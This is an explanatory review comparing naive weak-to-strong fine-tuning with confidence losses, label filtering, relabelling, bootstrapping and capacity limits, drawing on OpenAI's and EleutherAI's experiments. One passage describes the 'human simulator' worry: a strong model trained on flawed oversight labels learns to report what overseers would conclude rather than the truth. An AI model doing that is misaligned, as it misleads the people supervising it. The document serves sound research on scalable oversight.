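# Do debiasing and noise-handling methods beat naive weak-to-strong fine-tuning? The evidence from systematic comparisons

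## What is compared in these experiments, and what counts as beating the baseline?

Weak-to-strong training teaches a large language model a task using labels from a smaller, less accurate model. Researchers expect that people will have to supervise future AI systems whose work they cannot fully check, and that human labels will contain mistakes. Weak-to-strong training reproduces this problem on a small scale. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set up the experiment at OpenAI with a small model in place of the fallible human. They tested whether a much larger model trained on the small model's answers would repeat its mistakes or do better.

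The simplest method fine-tunes the large model on the small model's labels as if they were all correct. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already learned from a large body of general text and training it further on examples of one task. Researchers have since proposed many corrections to this method, some from the older literature on wrong labels and some from work on biased data. Whether the corrections beat the simplest method depends a good deal on how performance is measured and what is held fixed.

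### From one dataset to three scores

The experiments start with an ordinary dataset for which the researchers have the correct answers, or true labels. Most of the datasets are yes-or-no tasks on text. Burns and colleagues converted multiple-choice questions to this form by pairing each question with one candidate answer at a time, labeled 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

1. Split the data into a part for training the small model, a part for training the large model and a part for testing. Examples that share a question should stay in the same part, so that the small model never labels a question whose answer it has already seen.
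2. Fine-tune the small model on the true labels of the first part. This is the weak supervisor.
3. Run the weak supervisor on the second part and record its predictions. These are the weak labels, and they are usually probabilities: 0.8 for "this answer is probably right", say, and not a flat 1.
4. Fine-tune the large pretrained model on the second part with the weak labels. This is the strong student, whose training is not supposed to use the true labels at all.
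5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling, a reference point for what the large model can do with good supervision.
6. Score all three models on the test part, against true labels.

EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with openly available models in 2024, lists one more split, a validation set with weak labels used only to decide when to stop training the student. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic kept the same arrangement in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) and added a second test set from different sources to see whether the student's skill carries over to them.

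Step 4 without any correction is naive fine-tuning, the baseline that every other method has to beat. It uses the standard cross-entropy loss. For one example with weak label w, to which the student gives probability s, the loss is

−[w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s)]

and it is smallest when s equals w. Taken literally, then, naive fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor, mistakes included.

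### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 0.70 on the test set, the student 0.80 and the ceiling 0.90. The student has gained 0.10 out of a possible 0.20, so PGR is 0.5. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly scores 0.70 and has a PGR of 0. But a student can also score 0.70 by correcting some of the supervisor's mistakes and adding as many of its own. This is one reason Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor agree.

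PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a student at 0.65 has a PGR of −0.25, and a student at 0.92 has a PGR of 1.1. A student can score above the ceiling because the ceiling is one training run on a finite set of examples, and another run of the same model may well score higher. PGR also magnifies small differences when the supervisor and ceiling have similar scores. If they score 0.88 and 0.90, a change of 0.01 in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5. Studies also calculate PGR from different metrics. Burns and colleagues used accuracy on their text tasks, while EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A PGR of 0.5 in one study is therefore not quite equivalent to 0.5 in the other.

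A student beats its supervisor when PGR is above 0, but naive fine-tuning usually achieves this already, so a positive PGR is no evidence in favour of a new method. The method has to score higher than naive fine-tuning does with the same student and the same weak labels. In the worked example, a method that lifts the student from 0.80 to 0.82 reaches a PGR of 0.6, but naive fine-tuning accounts for 0.5 of that and the method adds only 0.1. Reaching the ceiling is a separate standard. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved for a simplified linear student with several supervisors that beating the combined supervisors, beating the best single supervisor and matching a student trained on clean labels are different benchmarks, and that passing one does not imply passing another.

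### Why a student can surpass its supervisor

Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains how a student trained to imitate a weaker model can outperform it. A large model pretrained on many product reviews already represents the difference between praise and complaint, so the weak labels only have to indicate that this difference is the relevant one. The supervisor's particular errors don't match any distinction the student has learned as well. On their account, the student therefore learns the true task more easily than the errors over a short training run.

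EleutherAI put the same idea in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, since those rules fit the labels exactly. But the student starts with a higher prior on the truth, and with limited data that prior can outweigh the labels. This account also implies that with infinite data, naive fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor, as Burns and colleagues pointed out. PGR would then be zero, so good recovery depends on the student fitting its labels rather badly.

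Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made part of this precise. They considered squared error and a student that picks the best fit to the weak labels from a convex set of functions (any mixture of two functions in the set is also in the set). If the truth lies in that set too, then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The argument is geometric. The student is the point of the set nearest to the supervisor, so the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. With a supervisor's error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. The student gains by whatever part of the supervisor's error it is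 unable to reproduce.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the student's set contains the truth, or nearly does. Li and Cai drop that assumption and give two examples in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error, so the supervisors' accuracy alone does not determine what the student will learn. Both analyses concern simpler learners than a fully fine-tuned language model.

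In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support for the role of pretraining. As students, they used hundreds of intermediate snapshots from the pretraining of two families of language models. Early snapshots failed to surpass the supervisor, but later ones succeeded. They acknowledge that other theoretical work obtains the effect without pretraining, for example through strong regularisation (a penalty or constraint that keeps the student simple), so pretraining is probably the main cause in language models but not the only possible one.

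*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes more of the student's improvement to the supervisor. It argues that the two models have complementary knowledge, because the supervisor learned from true labels that the student never saw, and that the student can combine what it learns from the supervisor with its existing knowledge. This is compatible with the pretraining account, but it means that some of the recovered performance may come from new knowledge rather than from knowledge the student already had.

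A strong student could instead learn to predict what its supervisor would say, including the supervisor's mistakes. Alignment researchers worried about this before anyone ran these experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined training an AI system to answer questions about events that its human overseers can see only through a camera. The system might become a "direct translator", which reports what its own model of the world contains, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human would conclude from the footage. Whenever the human labels contain a mistake, training favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake. Burns and colleagues conceded that their experiment may understate the danger. Their students had no special reason to represent the habits of a small language model, whereas a future system trained on vast amounts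 of human writing will probably represent human habits, including errors, very well.

### Random errors and systematic ones

The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) distinguish noise where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class from noise where it also depends on the individual example. Most methods in their survey deal with the first kind.

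If one label in five is wrong at random in a yes-or-no task, 80% of the examples whose true answer is yes are still labeled yes, regardless of their text. A student that fits these labels as well as possible gives yes a probability of 0.8 on those examples. This is above one half, so the student still answers correctly. With enough data, it can learn the right answers despite the errors. If the same number of errors fall on the longest texts instead, a student that fits the labels perfectly learns to answer long texts wrongly, and more data reinforces this. Burns and colleagues built artificial labels of both kinds, with the same overall error rate, to study the difference.

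Systematic errors also arise without anyone planting them. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors whose training data contain few examples of a minority group. Such a supervisor can learn to rely on a feature that predicts the right answer for the majority but not for the minority, so its mistakes are concentrated in the minority. All of a weak supervisor's errors are predictable in principle, since it is a fixed program that gives the same output for the same input. An error is random for practical purposes if the particular student, with the amount of training it gets, cannot find the pattern.

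Noise-handling methods try to limit the damage from wrong labels, whatever their pattern. A simple one trains the student only on the examples the supervisor is most confident about. If the supervisor gives one review a probability of 0.97 and another 0.55, the method keeps the first and drops the second. This works to the extent that the supervisor's mistakes are concentrated in its low-confidence labels, so it doesn't help when the supervisor is confidently wrong about every long text.

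Debiasing methods target a particular pattern. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, worked on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where models tend to answer "yes" if the two sentences share the same words. They first trained a "bias-only" model that uses only such features. They then trained the main model in combination with it, in the simplest version by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer and computing the loss on the product. Because the bias-only model already supplies the shortcut, learning it does little to reduce the main model's loss, so training favors other features. Only the main model is used at test time.

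The recipe does not transfer easily to weak-to-strong training. It requires knowing the bias beforehand, and Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as an especially hard debiasing problem because the bias is unknown. Also, in the work of Clark and colleagues, the shortcut usually led to the correct training label and failed only on the later test data, while in weak-to-strong training the training labels themselves contain errors.

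### What a fair comparison holds fixed

We can attribute a difference in score to a method only if it and the baseline use the same weak supervisor and labels, pretrained student, data splits, tuning effort and stopping rule. The stopping rule matters more here than in most machine learning because a student may learn the true task first and the supervisor's errors afterwards. Stopping early can therefore limit how many of those errors the student learns, and a method can look better than the baseline only because it stopped sooner. Using the true labels to tune or to decide when to stop is worse, because the method isn't supposed to have that information. The ceiling should also be trained under matching conditions. When Burns and colleagues gave a student an extra round of training on unlabelled text, they gave the ceiling model the same extra round.

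Unequal tuning has misled researchers in other areas. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 algorithms for training language models, most of which had been claimed to be much faster than the standard one. Most of the apparent advantage disappeared when all 11 were carefully tuned.

A sweep is an experiment that runs many methods over many datasets under shared settings. EleutherAI, for instance, used one pair of models and one set of learning rates throughout. Shared settings can still be unfair, since a learning rate that suits one loss function may suit another badly, but they aren't chosen to favor one method.

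Papers that introduce a method usually also compare it with others. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is typical, with baselines that include naive fine-tuning and several rival methods. But the inventors choose how to run all of them. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) points out that they can handicap a baseline by accident, for instance with a learning-rate schedule that they know suits the new technique but have never checked on the old one. Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, add that inventors develop a method on the same datasets they later report, and that they will look for a programming error when their own method does badly but tend to accept a rival's poor result. In a small test, *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) evaluated four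 new methods under the study design of another paper, and three of them did worse.

Boulesteix and Eugster call a comparison neutral if it is the main purpose of the article, the researchers have no particular stake in one of the methods, and they choose the datasets, methods and criteria on rational grounds. By that standard, OpenAI's study is only partly neutral, because OpenAI proposed its own loss function. EleutherAI's study comes closer, although EleutherAI also tried some variants it had devised. A neutral comparison can still be too small. Boulesteix and Eugster thought that ten to fifteen datasets were probably too few, because the relative performance of methods varies so much between datasets, and the text-classification sweeps in this field use little more than twenty.

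## How do the tested methods change training?

Every correction to naive fine-tuning has to weaken the student's reward for copying its supervisor, without using any true labels. It can draw on only a few sources of information: the supervisor's confidence in each label, the proportion of yes and no answers in the task, and what the pretrained student already tends to predict. Most of the methods that OpenAI and EleutherAI tried depend on the student's tendencies. They change the loss, the training examples, the labels, or how far training can move the student's weights.

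### Regularisation as a prior

EleutherAI's Bayesian account of weak-to-strong generalisation draws on an analogy with regularisation. Suppose training minimises

loss on the weak labels + λ · penalty(student)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is cross-entropy summed over the examples, the result is the most probable student given the labels and a prior proportional to exp(−λ · penalty). An ideal penalty would be small for distinctions that the pretrained student finds natural and large for the supervisor's quirks. Nobody knows how to write that penalty down, so the methods approximate it in various ways.

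A prior in favour of the true rule can delay imitation of the supervisor, but enough conflicting examples can outweigh it. Suppose the true rule starts out a million times as probable as the supervisor's rule, and that wherever the two rules conflict, the weak label is four times as probable under the supervisor's rule. After ten such examples the odds are roughly even, because 4 to the power of 10 is about a million, and further examples make the supervisor's rule more probable. A method that halves the weight of every label only postpones this, because the factor falls from 4 to 2 and the odds become roughly even after twenty conflicts instead of ten.

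The prior also has to favour the truth, but it favours whatever pretraining made easy to learn. When most written text on a question repeats a misconception, the prior may favour that misconception. Nearly all the methods below share this weakness.

### Changes to the target or the loss

The effect of a loss function is easiest to see in its gradient. The student computes a score z for each example and converts it to a probability s, where z = log(s / (1 − s)). For cross-entropy with a fixed target y, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is

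s − y

or prediction minus target. Training moves z in the opposite direction, so a positive gradient lowers the student's probability. Take an example with a weak label of 0.3 on which the student predicts 0.8. The supervisor leans towards no and the student towards yes. Under naive fine-tuning the target is 0.3 and the gradient is 0.5, a strong push towards the supervisor's answer.

**The confidence loss.** Burns and colleagues add a term that rewards the student for agreeing with a hardened copy of its own prediction:

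L = (1 − a) · CE(s, w) + a · CE(s, hard(s))

Here CE(s, y) is the cross-entropy of prediction s against target y, and hard(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Since cross-entropy is linear in the target, this is the same as training on one mixed target:

L = CE(s, (1 − a) · w + a · hard(s))

With a = 0.5 and a threshold below 0.8, the target in the example is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The initial gradient is 0.15, compared with 0.5 under naive fine-tuning. More importantly, the gradient reaches zero at 0.65, where the student still answers yes, whereas naive fine-tuning would have continued to 0.3 and reversed the answer. With a = 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its disagreement.

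The same loss has another stopping point here. If the student had started at 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5, its hardened prediction would have been 0 and the target 0.15. The added term keeps the student on whichever side of the threshold it starts. Burns and colleagues therefore raise the weight a gradually from 0 to its full value over the first 20% of training. At the start, the student's predictions carry little information about the task, and hardening them would fix its guesses in place. In the example, the target stays below one half on either side until a reaches about 0.29, so for the first half of a warm-up to 0.5 the weak label still determines which way the student moves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) count the need to tune the warm-up length carefully as a drawback of the method.

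The threshold adapts to the student's predictions. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of the examples in each batch fall above it, while EleutherAI, whose code processed one example at a time, used the median of the last 32 predictions. Without such a rule, a student that predicted yes on most examples would reinforce that bias until it predicted yes on all of them. The rule relies on outside knowledge that half of the true answers are yes, which was correct on average because Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets. If only 20% of the answers were yes, a student that ranked every example perfectly would still harden 30% of them to the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the proportion from the weak labels in such cases, but then a supervisor that labels too many examples yes would bias the threshold. Even with balanced data, a random batch of 32 contains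 exactly 16 yes answers only about one time in seven, so some examples near the threshold get the wrong hardened label.

The confidence loss relies on the student usually being right when it disagrees with the supervisor. If the true answer is no, the arithmetic above is the same, so the student stays at 0.65 and keeps its mistake even though the supervisor was right. The loss also doesn't help once the student has learned a supervisor's error, because the hardened prediction repeats the error with more certainty than the weak label had.

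**The entropy version.** EleutherAI also tried using the student's prediction without hardening it, which turns the added term into a penalty on entropy, the uncertainty of the student's prediction:

L = (1 − a) · CE(s, w) + a · H(s), where H(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

The penalty pushes predictions away from 0.5 without using a threshold. The mixed target would be 0.55 in the example, but it changes with the student's prediction, so the gradient is not simply prediction minus target. The gradient is 0.14, close to that of the confidence loss, but the two losses lead to different final predictions. At a = 0.5, the entropy penalty is never strong enough to keep a student's prediction on the opposite side of 0.5 from its weak label, and the student in the example falls to about 0.10. At a = 0.75, it would settle near 0.90 instead. Burns and colleagues tried a similar entropy term,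 as well as a squared term, −(s − 0.5)², that rewards distance from 0.5.

Xu and colleagues offer some theoretical support for encouraging confidence. They show that the student's expected cross-entropy on the true labels is at most the supervisor's, minus a measure of the disagreement between the two, plus the student's entropy and a residual. They conclude that lower entropy helps the student surpass its supervisor. But sharpening the student's predictions also changes the disagreement and the residual, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a more confident student performs better.

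**The product target.** Another loss from Burns and colleagues multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1:

target = w·s / (w·s + (1 − w)(1 − s))

In the example, the target is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, and the gradient is 0.17. The target is recomputed at each step and treated as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. This resembles the confidence loss at first, but the product adds the supervisor's log-odds to the student's. A weak label of 0.3 has negative log-odds, so the target is always lower than the student's current prediction, and repeated training on this example alone would eventually take the student to 0. The method preserves the student's disagreement with the supervisor by slowing the student's movement. For a student at 0.99, the gradient is only 0.013, compared with 0.69 under naive fine-tuning,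 and a short training run may end before the student has moved far. The product needs no threshold and no comparison between examples in a batch, which is why Burns and colleagues thought it might extend to tasks where the model writes text. Unlike the product that Clark and colleagues used for debiasing, it uses no bias-only model.

**Generalised cross-entropy.** The label-noise literature offers losses that pay less attention to labels the model finds implausible. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed

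L = (1 − f^q) / q

where f is the probability the student gives to the labeled answer and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is proportional to absolute error. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by f^q. If we harden the weak label of 0.3 to a plain no, the student gives the labeled answer a probability of 0.2, and with q = 0.7 the multiplier is 0.32. If the student had given that answer 0.8, the multiplier would have been 0.86. Labels that contradict the student therefore count for less, though they still pull in the supervisor's direction.

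The justification is clearest for absolute error, where the losses for yes and no always add up to a constant C. If the loss on the correct label is L and a fraction e of labels are wrong, the expected loss is

(1 − e) · L + e · (C − L) = (1 − 2e) · L + e · C

As long as the supervisor's error rate e is below one half, minimising the expected absolute error on its labels also minimises L, the loss on clean labels. Training with absolute error is slow, however, because it gives hard examples no extra weight. An intermediate value of q gives up some robustness to wrong labels for faster learning. Zhang and Sabuncu assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. If the supervisor instead gets 90% of long texts wrong, the factor 1 − 2e that multiplies L is −0.8 for those texts, and minimising the loss teaches the student the wrong answer.

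Zhang and Sabuncu also describe a truncated version, which ignores any example for which f is below a cut-off. With two answers and a cut-off of 0.5, this removes every example where the student disagrees with the label. They warn against using it at the start of training, because the student's predictions are still unreliable and the cut-off would exclude many good examples.

**Reverse KL divergence.** Cross-entropy differs from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, only by a term that the student can't affect. The divergence is asymmetric, and reversing it gives

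s log(s / w) + (1 − s) log((1 − s) / (1 − w))

The forward version heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to an answer that the supervisor gives some probability. The reverse version mainly penalises the student for putting probability on an answer to which the supervisor gives almost none. Both are smallest when the student matches the weak label exactly, so reversing the divergence matters only when the student can't or doesn't fit the labels fully. The reverse version's gradient is 0.36 in the example and 0.05 for a student at 0.99, so a confident student moves slowly here too.

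Xu and colleagues focus on reverse cross-entropy, −[s log w + (1 − s) log(1 − w)], which is reverse KL plus the student's entropy. This loss pushes the student towards full confidence in whichever answer the supervisor prefers, even if the preference is slight. They prove that, for yes-or-no tasks, shrinking the labels towards 0.5 doesn't change the best student. They also propose a mixed loss that applies reverse cross-entropy to the least confident 5% to 30% of labels and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. Using reverse cross-entropy on low-confidence labels makes sense if a label such as 0.45 still favours the right answer more often than the wrong one. If these labels are systematically wrong, the student becomes confident in their errors.

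The table gives the gradient of each loss in the example, and the prediction the student would approach if it trained on that example alone.

| Loss (weak label 0.3, student at 0.8) | Gradient | Eventual prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Naive cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Confidence loss, a = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Entropy version, a = 0.5 | 0.14 | about 0.10 |
| Product target | 0.17 | 0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7, label hardened to no | 0.26 | 0 |
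| Reverse KL | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0 |

At these settings, only the confidence loss lets the student disagree with a label indefinitely. In real training, however, all examples share the same weights and a run lasts only a few passes over the data, so a smaller gradient on disputed labels may be enough if the student meanwhile learns the right rule from the undisputed ones.

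### Changes to the training examples

Some methods leave the loss unchanged and remove labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues tested versions of confidence thresholding that kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. Selecting within each class ensures that the student still gets examples of "no" when the supervisor is more confident in its "yes" answers. The method assumes that the supervisor is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that labels of 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. It also discards a lot of data and keeps mostly examples the supervisor found easy, so the student has to generalize to hard cases without labels for them. EPFL's *CW PO*, a method for training on comparisons between pairs of answers, avoids a sharp cut-off by weighting each example's loss according to the weak model's confidence.

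EleutherAI's confidence window makes the selection by the student's confidence and keeps the examples on which the student is unsure. It excludes an example whenever

|s − 0.5| > c

where c is the median confidence of the weak labels, measured in the same way. If half of the weak labels lie between 0.25 and 0.75, c is 0.25. A student prediction of 0.8 is 0.3 away from one half, so the example drops out, and a weak label of 0.3 can no longer pull the student down. The exclusion depends on the student's current prediction, so an example can return if training on other examples makes the student less certain. The window assumes that the student needs no further teaching where it is already confident. A confident mistake receives no correction, even from a supervisor that is right.

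Other filters remove examples whose labels don't match those of similar texts. EleutherAI ran the training texts through the pretrained student, Llama 3 8B, and recorded its activations at layer 16 of 32. These are lists of numbers that represent each text, and they tend to be similar for texts the model treats as similar. EleutherAI then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the weak label from the activations, and removed the 10% of examples where the probe's prediction differed most from the weak label.

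One probe was k-nearest neighbours with k = 50, which predicts the average weak label of the 50 most similar examples. If a review has a weak label of 0.3 and its neighbours average 0.85, the disagreement is 0.55 and the review is a likely candidate for removal. The other probe was logistic regression, which draws a single flat boundary through the activations, with a penalty on large weights. The value of k and the strength of the penalty control how much each probe smooths the labels. With k = 1, one mislabelled neighbour is enough to make a prediction wrong, while setting k to the size of the dataset gives every example the same prediction.

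TopoFilter uses the shape of the whole dataset as well as each point's neighbours. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise*, describe the procedure for a network in training:

1. Link examples that are among each other's nearest neighbours in the activations. A link needs only one of the two to count the other as a neighbour.
2. For each class, keep only the examples with that label and the links between them.
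3. Find the largest connected group in each class and discard everything outside it.
4. Among the examples that remain, discard any for which fewer than a fraction ζ of the nearest neighbours share its label.
5. Train on what is left, recompute the activations and repeat.

The third step removes isolated examples, such as a single text labeled yes among hundreds labeled no. The fourth removes examples at the edges of each group, where the classes meet and wrong labels are more common. EleutherAI used the method to filter the data before training the student, again with k = 50, and adjusted ζ to remove 10% of the data. On seven datasets, the third step had already removed more than 10%.

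Wu and colleagues prove that with enough data the filter makes the labels purer and keeps most of the correct ones. Their proof assumes that wrong labels occur independently of the input and at a rate below one half in each class. It also constrains ζ, which must exceed 0.6 if, for example, 30% of true noes are labeled yes and 10% of true yeses are labeled no. Finally, it assumes that the region where each class clearly predominates is connected. If positive reviews of films and of restaurants form two separate clusters, the largest connected group contains only one of them, and the filter discards the other even if all its labels are correct.

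Any filter of this kind fails when the supervisor's errors lie close together in the student's activations. If the supervisor is wrong about nearly all long texts and the student represents long texts similarly, each wrong label has wrong neighbours and looks normal. The filter then removes the few correct labels in that region because they stand out.

### Changes to the labels

Filtering wastes the text of every example it drops, so EleutherAI also tried relabelling, which replaces all the weak labels with the probe's predictions and trains the student on those. The probe is fitted to the same examples it relabels, so relabelling changes nothing if the probe can reproduce every label it was given. With a 50-nearest-neighbour probe, an example's own label makes up at most a fiftieth of its new one. Relabelling relies on the same assumption as filtering but does more harm when that assumption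 fails, because a region of mostly wrong labels becomes uniformly wrong. The probe can also add mistakes that the supervisor never made. Burns and colleagues found that a linear boundary in the final activations doesn't fully capture most of their tasks, so a logistic probe may miss distinctions that the fully fine-tuned student could have learned.

In EleutherAI's strong-to-strong training, a student trained on the weak labels relabels its own training set, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model trains on the new labels. EleutherAI did this twice in succession. If the student is better than its supervisor, the new labels are better than the old ones, and a fresh copy that imitates them perfectly does no worse than the first student. The hope is that the fresh copy fails to reproduce some of the first student's errors, as that student did with its supervisor's.

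That hope is weaker in later rounds. The same model learned or introduced the errors in the new labels, so a fresh copy probably learns them more easily than it would learn the errors of a different, smaller model. EleutherAI points out that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever function is most natural for it, whether or not that function is related to the original task.

In bootstrapping, the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, so each chain had three rounds of training. For chess, they used a new set of 50,000 puzzles in each round.

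Bootstrapping trains a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. It assumes that a student recovers a good share of a small gap between its supervisor's score and the score it would reach with true labels, even when the supervisor itself learned from imperfect labels. Suppose four models would score 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 if trained on true labels. If the largest learns directly from the smallest and recovers half of the gap, it reaches 0.75. If each step of a chain recovers half of its gap, the second model reaches 0.65, the third 0.725 and the fourth about 0.81. But if each step recovers only a fifth, the fourth model reaches about 0.70, which is worse than learning directly from the smallest. Models from one family may also share weaknesses, so an error that survives the first step can pass through the whole chain.

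### Changes to the student's capacity

The remaining methods make it harder for the student to fit its labels, whatever those labels are. Burns and colleagues tried several standard ones:

- Weight decay shrinks the student's weights slightly at every step, which discourages large values.
- Dropout switches off a random selection of internal units during training, so that the student can't depend on any one of them.
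- LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns only an addition to it, B × A, where B and A are narrow matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.
- Linear-probe-then-fine-tune first trains only a new output layer on top of the frozen model and then trains everything. An untrained output layer sends arbitrary gradients into the layers below it, and the first stage is meant to prevent these from damaging what pretraining built.
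- Weight averaging maintains a running average of the student's weights during training, in which recent steps count most, and uses the average as the final model.

EleutherAI used LoRA with rank 8 for all its models, so its baseline already included a restriction that Burns and colleagues treated as a separate method. Initialisation can also leave less room for improvement. Burns and colleagues initialised the output layer of their text classifiers with the pretrained model's weights for producing "0" and "1", so the layer's starting weights weren't arbitrary even without a preliminary stage.

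All five methods assume that learning the true task requires a smaller or simpler change to the pretrained model than learning the supervisor's errors. This is plausible when the errors are the scattered confusions of a small language model. Burns and colleagues noted that their students were already bad at imitating such errors, so there was less imitation for capacity limits to prevent, and that the limits could matter more for a student that fits its weak labels well. The assumption is probably false for an error such as "answer no to every long text". Length is among the simplest properties of a text, so a student with little freedom to change may learn this shortcut more readily than a difficult judgement about content.

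Burns and colleagues also tried two ways of disrupting imitation without limiting the weights. They had the student rephrase each input and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. This should help against errors that depend on particular wording, but not those that depend on meaning. They also added random errors to the weak labels to make the supervisor's pattern harder to learn, though this also obscures the correct labels.

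Generative fine-tuning changes the student's prior. Before using any weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the task's own examples. When the data consisted of chatbot replies that people had compared, the student learned to produce both the preferred and the rejected replies, without seeing which were which. This is meant to make the relevant distinctions more prominent in the student, so that it needs fewer labels to identify them. But the training also makes other distinctions more prominent, such as length, tone and topic, so the student still needs the weak labels to tell which distinction is relevant.

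## What did OpenAI find when it tried many methods?

The comparison of methods began with OpenAI's Superalignment team, formed in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Burns and colleagues published the team's first paper that December. Their language models all came from the GPT-4 family and shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. Pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million from the smallest model to GPT-4 itself, which is now several generations old. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not the model OpenAI released as GPT-2.

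They ran the experiment on three kinds of task:

- **Text classification.** The 22 datasets cover ethical judgements, common sense, inference from one sentence to another, sentiment and similar subjects. The test sets contain equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing scores 50%.
- **Chess puzzles.** The model reads the moves of a game so far and writes the best next move. Supervisor and student each train on 50,000 puzzles. The weak label is the supervisor's single most likely move, with no probability attached.
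- **Reward modelling.** A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. The data were OpenAI's own comparisons for ChatGPT.

### Naive fine-tuning in the three settings

The naively fine-tuned student outperformed its supervisor in almost every pairing. The share of the gap it recovered depended heavily on the task.

The text datasets gave the best results. PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and far larger students. It rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

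On chess, PGR also rose with the supervisor's size but fell with the student's. It could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size but was near zero with the smallest supervisors. A positive PGR on chess doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning improved the student. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the larger models could already solve many puzzles without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues found that some students with much weaker supervisors performed worse after fine-tuning than before. PGR doesn't measure this loss because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling.

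Results were worst on reward modelling, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Reward modelling is also the task closest to how companies train chatbots, so Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human preferences may scale poorly to systems more capable than people.

In the text experiments, the students may have seen similar questions, with answers, during pretraining. A small image experiment avoided this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were linear classifiers on top of DINO models, which learn from images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The students scored 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, so their PGRs were about 58% and 42%. Students can therefore surpass their supervisor on a task whose labels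 they never saw in pretraining, although this experiment trained only the final layer.

### The confidence loss on text

The confidence loss, which mixes the weak label with the student's own hardened prediction, produced the largest improvement in the study. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR across the 22 datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues gave 62% and 90% as example accuracies for the supervisor and the ceiling. With those accuracies, a student would score 69% at a PGR of 25% and about 84% at a PGR of 80%. On many individual datasets, the student came close to its ceiling even with the smallest supervisors.

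The size of the gain is less clear than these figures suggest. In the introduction, Burns and colleagues write that naive fine-tuning of GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half of the gap, and that the confidence loss recovers nearly 80%. By that account, the confidence loss adds about 30 percentage points rather than 55, though either gain is large. Burns and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the lower baseline may refer to a smaller supervisor than the higher one.

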